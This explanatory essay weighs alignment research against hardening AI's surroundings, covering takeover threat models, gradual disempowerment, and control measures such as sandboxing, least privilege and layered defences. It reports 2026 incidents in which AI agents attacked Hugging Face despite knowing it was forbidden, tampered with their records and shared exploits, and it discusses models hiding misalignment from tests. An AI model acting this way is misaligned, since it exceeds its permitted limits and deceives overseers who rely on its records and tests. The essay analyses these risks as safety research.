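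If defending against a dangerous model is like playing chess against a stronger opponent, the Elo rating system gives a way to estimate the defender's chances. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The best programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best humans, which gives the human an expected score of about 0.01 per game.

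| Defender trails by | Expected score | Expected score after gaining 100 points | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 64% | 14 points |
| 400 points | 9% | 15% | 6 points |
| 800 points | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.8 points |
| 1,200 points | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.08 points |

If defending a society against AI works like this, the same security improvement is valuable against a model of similar ability but almost worthless against a far more capable one.

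However, both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A strong human player can beat the best programs in slow games if the program starts without its queen. A model's surroundings determine what it starts with, such as network access, money, machinery and people who act on its requests. Supporters of the objection can reply that a superior model would steal these things or persuade people to provide them, and that companies will give it many of them anyway because more access makes a model more useful.

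Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The criticism has some force, because if a superintelligence can by definition overcome any obstacle, the objection is true but doesn't show whether anybody will build one. According to Lawfare's review of the book, it remains unproven how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

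### Removing a hazard at its source

A rule from safety engineering seems to support the objection. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser in the chemical industry, afterwards urged companies to keep smaller stocks of dangerous substances, because "what you don't have, can't leak". The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ranks protective measures on a similar principle, and its five ranks have rough counterparts in AI.

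| Rank | Measure | At a chemical plant | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elimination | Stop using the toxic chemical | Don't build the model |
| 2 | Substitution | Use a safer chemical | Build a narrower or more trustworthy system |
| 3 | Engineering controls | Enclose the process | Cut the model off from outside networks |
| 4 | Administrative controls | Train staff and limit their shifts | Set rules for monitoring and release |
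| 5 | Protective equipment | Issue gloves and masks | Harden power grids and hospitals |

The lower ranks depend on people or equipment performing correctly every time, whereas a chemical that has been removed cannot escape if somebody makes a mistake. Much of the work on a model's surroundings belongs in the bottom three ranks, so the rule does favour work on the model.

The objection favours alignment less than it first appears to. An aligned model keeps its dangerous abilities but doesn't misuse them, so alignment resembles substitution, and only if developers can verify that it worked. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the task to a mission to Mars. Engineers can only approximate the planet's conditions in testing, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something. A space agency can pay for a second attempt, but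 people who have lost control of a superintelligence can't try again. Adler adds that rocket scientists have precise engineering, while AI companies are "still practicing alchemy" when they try to give their systems particular goals.

The top-ranked measure is not to build the model, so Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt. A halt requires rival governments to agree and to check that nobody is cheating, which is work on the model's surroundings. The objection is therefore much weaker against research on verification and cooperation, which the 2021 agenda barely covers, than against hardening infrastructure.

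### The time before models become unbeatable

The argument for systemic safety also covers less capable systems, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that better surroundings can matter a great deal for them. The value of this work depends partly on how long such systems remain the main danger. The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, predicted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI would begin to improve itself in a self-reinforcing loop within 2 to 10 years.

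Suppose, with invented figures, that the first vastly superior model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and that until it arrives, less capable systems have a fixed chance of causing one each year. Alignment research would halve only the first risk, and better surroundings would halve only the second. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of work takes off the total risk.

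| Yearly risk from less capable systems | Years until the superior model | Better surroundings remove | Alignment research removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.8 points | 9.8 points |
| 1% | 10 | 3.7 points | 9.0 points |
| 3% | 2 | 2.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 3% | 10 | 9.8 points | 7.4 points |

Alignment research does more than better surroundings in three of the four cases, the exception being when the wait is long and the systems built during it are quite dangerous. Even in the first row, better surroundings remove some risk, so the objection is a reason to do less of this work but not to abandon it.

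Better surroundings could also help developers catch a misaligned model before it becomes unbeatable. In 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden behaviour weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company's tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases show that people can find a model's faults while they can still correct them, but not how many faulty models pass unnoticed. Suppose that 20 models are misaligned, of which 18 are clumsy and 2 are skilled at hiding it. If tests catch 90% of the clumsy models and 10% of the skilled ones, the developer will catch about 16 and miss about 4, and about half of those it misses will be skilled. Its record will look reassuring even though the models it caught were mainly the less dangerous ones.

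For skilled models, safeguards that depend on how a model behaves in tests are less useful than limits that apply whatever it intends, such as short-lived passwords and network access restricted to approved sites.

### What alignment leaves undecided

Some researchers reply that even perfect alignment would leave much of the danger in place. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the 2020 agenda on existential safety with Andrew Critch, makes this argument in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He asks what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. He doubts that current laws and norms would still work, because people would exploit flaws that they are now too limited to use. He then imagines that only Sam Altman of OpenAI woke up a million times smarter.

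The two cases correspond to two meanings of alignment. If models do what each user wants, the result might be something like anarchy, though norms could adapt if the change were smooth enough. If they do what their developer wants, one company gains extreme power. In both cases the models are aligned with somebody, and the outcome depends on what that user or company wants and who can restrain that user or company.

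Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger", in which a model is aligned enough to sell but not enough to trust. Developers don't have much reason to release a badly aligned model, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the model becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and developers face strong pressure to release it. His example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths. If the owner had to pay 10 million dollars for each death, roughly the value that US regulators put on a life, the total would be 80 billion dollars.

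He expects people would probably die very quickly if such systems existed. His figures don't quite support this, since a thousand such systems a year would bring a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, or about 10 per cent over a century. But the incentive he describes would exist even if the odds were much higher, because the owner bears only a tiny part of the loss.

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues more broadly that no field of technical research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

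These replies show that alignment is not enough, but not that surroundings could contain a superior model with the wrong goals. Alignment and safer surroundings could both be necessary. Suppose humanity avoids catastrophe only if alignment succeeds and institutions also keep the owners of aligned models in check, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 25 per cent, and raising either chance to 75 per cent lifts it to 37.5 per cent. On these assumptions the objection does not give alignment priority, even though no institution could make up for a failure of alignment.

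### Gradual disempowerment

Other researchers describe catastrophes that need no misaligned model. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on people. This dependence works without anyone intending it, alongside the deliberate control people have through voting and consumer choice. AI could weaken both.

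| System | What ties it to people now | How AI could loosen the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending | Firms replace workers, who then have less to spend, and production shifts towards what AI systems need |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, and those that ruin a community tend to disappear with it | AI systems create and spread ideas that no longer need human carriers |
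| States | Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers and officials who may refuse orders | Governments tax AI profits instead, and automate policing and administration |

Competition drives the change. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that delegates more, and a country that does so fears falling behind its rivals. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

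The systems also undermine one another. If machines take most jobs, a government could tax their output and distribute the money. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer depend on their work, so they would have less influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive because they don't need taxpayers.

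The paper distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay comfortable but lose influence. For example, if national income grows sixfold while workers' share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, their total wages stay the same. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. The paper argues that this could end in extinction and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

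Alignment could even speed up the process, because companies will delegate more to reliable models than to unreliable ones. Kulveit and colleagues thus answer the objection from superior capability by arguing that work on the model lowers one hazard but raises exposure to another. Their argument doesn't vindicate the research proposals of 2021, because better intrusion detectors would do nothing for a worker who has lost bargaining power. Their own proposals include ways to measure human influence, limits on the influence of AI, and stronger human control over institutions.

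### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are sudden events such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative process to climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

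The mechanism starts with a disturbance, such as a software fault or a wave of disinformation, which spreads through the links between economic, political and military systems. Feedback then amplifies it. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, the system passes a threshold beyond which it cannot recover.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs have disappeared. Manipulation by AI assistants has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. In terms of the risk formula, accumulative risk is mostly a steady increase in vulnerability, much like the fragile societies in the "boring apocalypse" of Liu and colleagues. Cybersecurity research has a larger role here than in gradual disempowerment,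 because attackers cause several of the harms.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats both accounts as gradual loss of control, which it classes as unintentional and involving many agents. It concludes that much of the remedy must come downstream, through managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's economic needs are met.

The main criticism of the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues is that society hardly reacts in them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that nearly all the feedback they describe makes things worse, while real societies also push back. He cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812; the American screenwriters who struck in 2023, partly over AI; and current protests against AI companies. He expects stronger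 resistance this time because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and better placed to organise. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but his historical example also counts against him, since the Luddites failed to stop the machines. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that resistance might be weaker in future, because automated surveillance and policing could stop a protest before it put pressure on the government. Jedlička thinks they dismiss the possibility of conflict too quickly. If conflict broke out, it could slow AI down, or it could be a catastrophe itself. His account therefore makes the future less predictable, but it doesn't make the surroundings less important.

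Economic data cannot yet settle the question. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, agree with the journalist Derek Thompson that US growth has been average and unemployment has stayed below 5 per cent, which counts against rapid displacement of workers. But in the economic model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete, so ordinary figures now are consistent with either a harmless or a harmful future.

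### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of the objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide the path to loss of control into two steps. In the first, AI becomes more capable, and in the second, that capability gives it power. They accept that capability will keep growing, but they want to prevent capable systems from gaining power. Believers in superintelligence, they say, have given up on that and rely on alignment instead.

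Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for limiting power include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, and least privilege, which means giving each user only the access it needs. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream safety, which concerns what a general model might do in any use, from downstream safety, which concerns a system in one particular use. Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the defence downstream.

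*AI safety is not a model property* (2024) makes the best argument for working on the surroundings, using misuse as its case. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or file, can look exactly like an ordinary work email. The malicious part is on the linked page, which the model writing the email never sees, so the model could refuse to help only by refusing to write emails at all. Filters that scan incoming mail and block known malicious sites work no matter who wrote the message. The essay also applies the point to biological weapons, where making and spreading a pathogen is harder than finding information about it.

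The essay admits exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This seems right. The phishing argument works because an attacker can hide the purpose from the model, but the purpose isn't hidden from an agent that plans an attack by itself. Many of OpenAI's agents, for example, acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Better alignment could have stopped them, so the case for putting defences outside the model is weaker for misaligned agents than for human misuse.

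Narayanan and Kapoor think that downstream defences will also protect against misaligned models. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements ruled it out. But the astronomers treated 2 per cent as a reason to look harder. If misalignment is a speculative risk, that is likewise a reason to study it more rather than ignore it, and Narayanan and Kapoor would fund that research.

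They also argue that companies will give AI consequential work only after it has proved reliable at less important tasks. They say a robot that stole paperclips because somebody asked for them quickly would be shut down and redesigned immediately. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this claim, because OpenAI kept testing its agents after seeing them break rules. The danger also came from unreleased models, whereas they expect it to come mainly from use.

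Other evidence from 2026 supports them. The most reliable remedy for the same attack is a sealed test environment, which lies outside the model. Effects on employment have also been slow, as they predicted. They forecast that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecast about political events remains open, because language models had come close to the best forecasters by late 2025 and it fails only if the models pull clearly ahead. They discount existing persuasion tests in which people gave up a 20-pound bonus to charity, since many people donate willingly.

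In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They propose investing in society's resilience. They point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws faster than any person could, and that defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson also argues for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

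Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting access to powerful models. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas rivals can match a leading AI model within months. Restrictions would also deprive defenders of tools. This position contradicts the rule of removing a hazard at its source, and they recognise the conflict. Encouraging freely available models spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable system if it is not. Transparency and better-protected infrastructure are useful in both cases, so they are easier to justify when nobody knows which view is correct.

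### The facts that divide the positions

In a later guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that opposing worldviews can each seem self-evident to the people who hold them. But much of this dispute depends on facts that evidence could settle.

The objection depends partly on how fast capability outruns defence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Slow adoption holds back hospitals and power companies but, as they note, not attackers. AISI estimates that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a defender that takes a year to install protection built with the latest models faces attackers whose models can handle tasks about six times as long. If it takes three months, the ratio is about 1.6. Slow adoption therefore delays defences as well as protecting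 jobs. AI Futures Project disputes that adoption is slow, arguing that the boldest users set the pace. It cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, although hospitals had officially adopted few AI systems.

People also disagree about whether warning signs will appear before a model becomes too dangerous to contain. The incidents of 2026 support those who expect warnings, since the models caused limited harm while they could still be contained. But the same agents tampered with their records, so later warnings may be harder to see. The most informative evidence would come from developers who train models to hide a wrong goal and then measure how often their own tests find it as the models improve. If the detection rate fell with each generation, the objection would become much stronger.

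Finally, the value of layered protection depends on whether the layers fail together. A shared flaw can cause this, as in the example of the four safeguards, but a persistent attacker can also get through every layer without one. Suppose three layers each stop 90 per cent of attempts. An attacker that must pass all three in one go has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each try, and about a 9 per cent chance over 90 tries. If it doesn't have to repeat the layers it has already passed, it can make 30 tries at each layer in turn, and its chance of passing all three rises to 88 per cent.

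A fourth layer of the same quality, with 30 more tries to attack it, lowers this only to 84 per cent. Forcing the intruder to start again after each failure, for example by replacing passwords and wiping compromised machines, brings it back to 9 per cent. This strongly supports work on the surroundings against models at the level of 2026, which relied on many attempts and on a message board to share their discoveries. These measures do not help against a model that gets past each layer 90 per cent of the time on the first attempt, because it would pass all three layers on a single try 73 per cent of the time.
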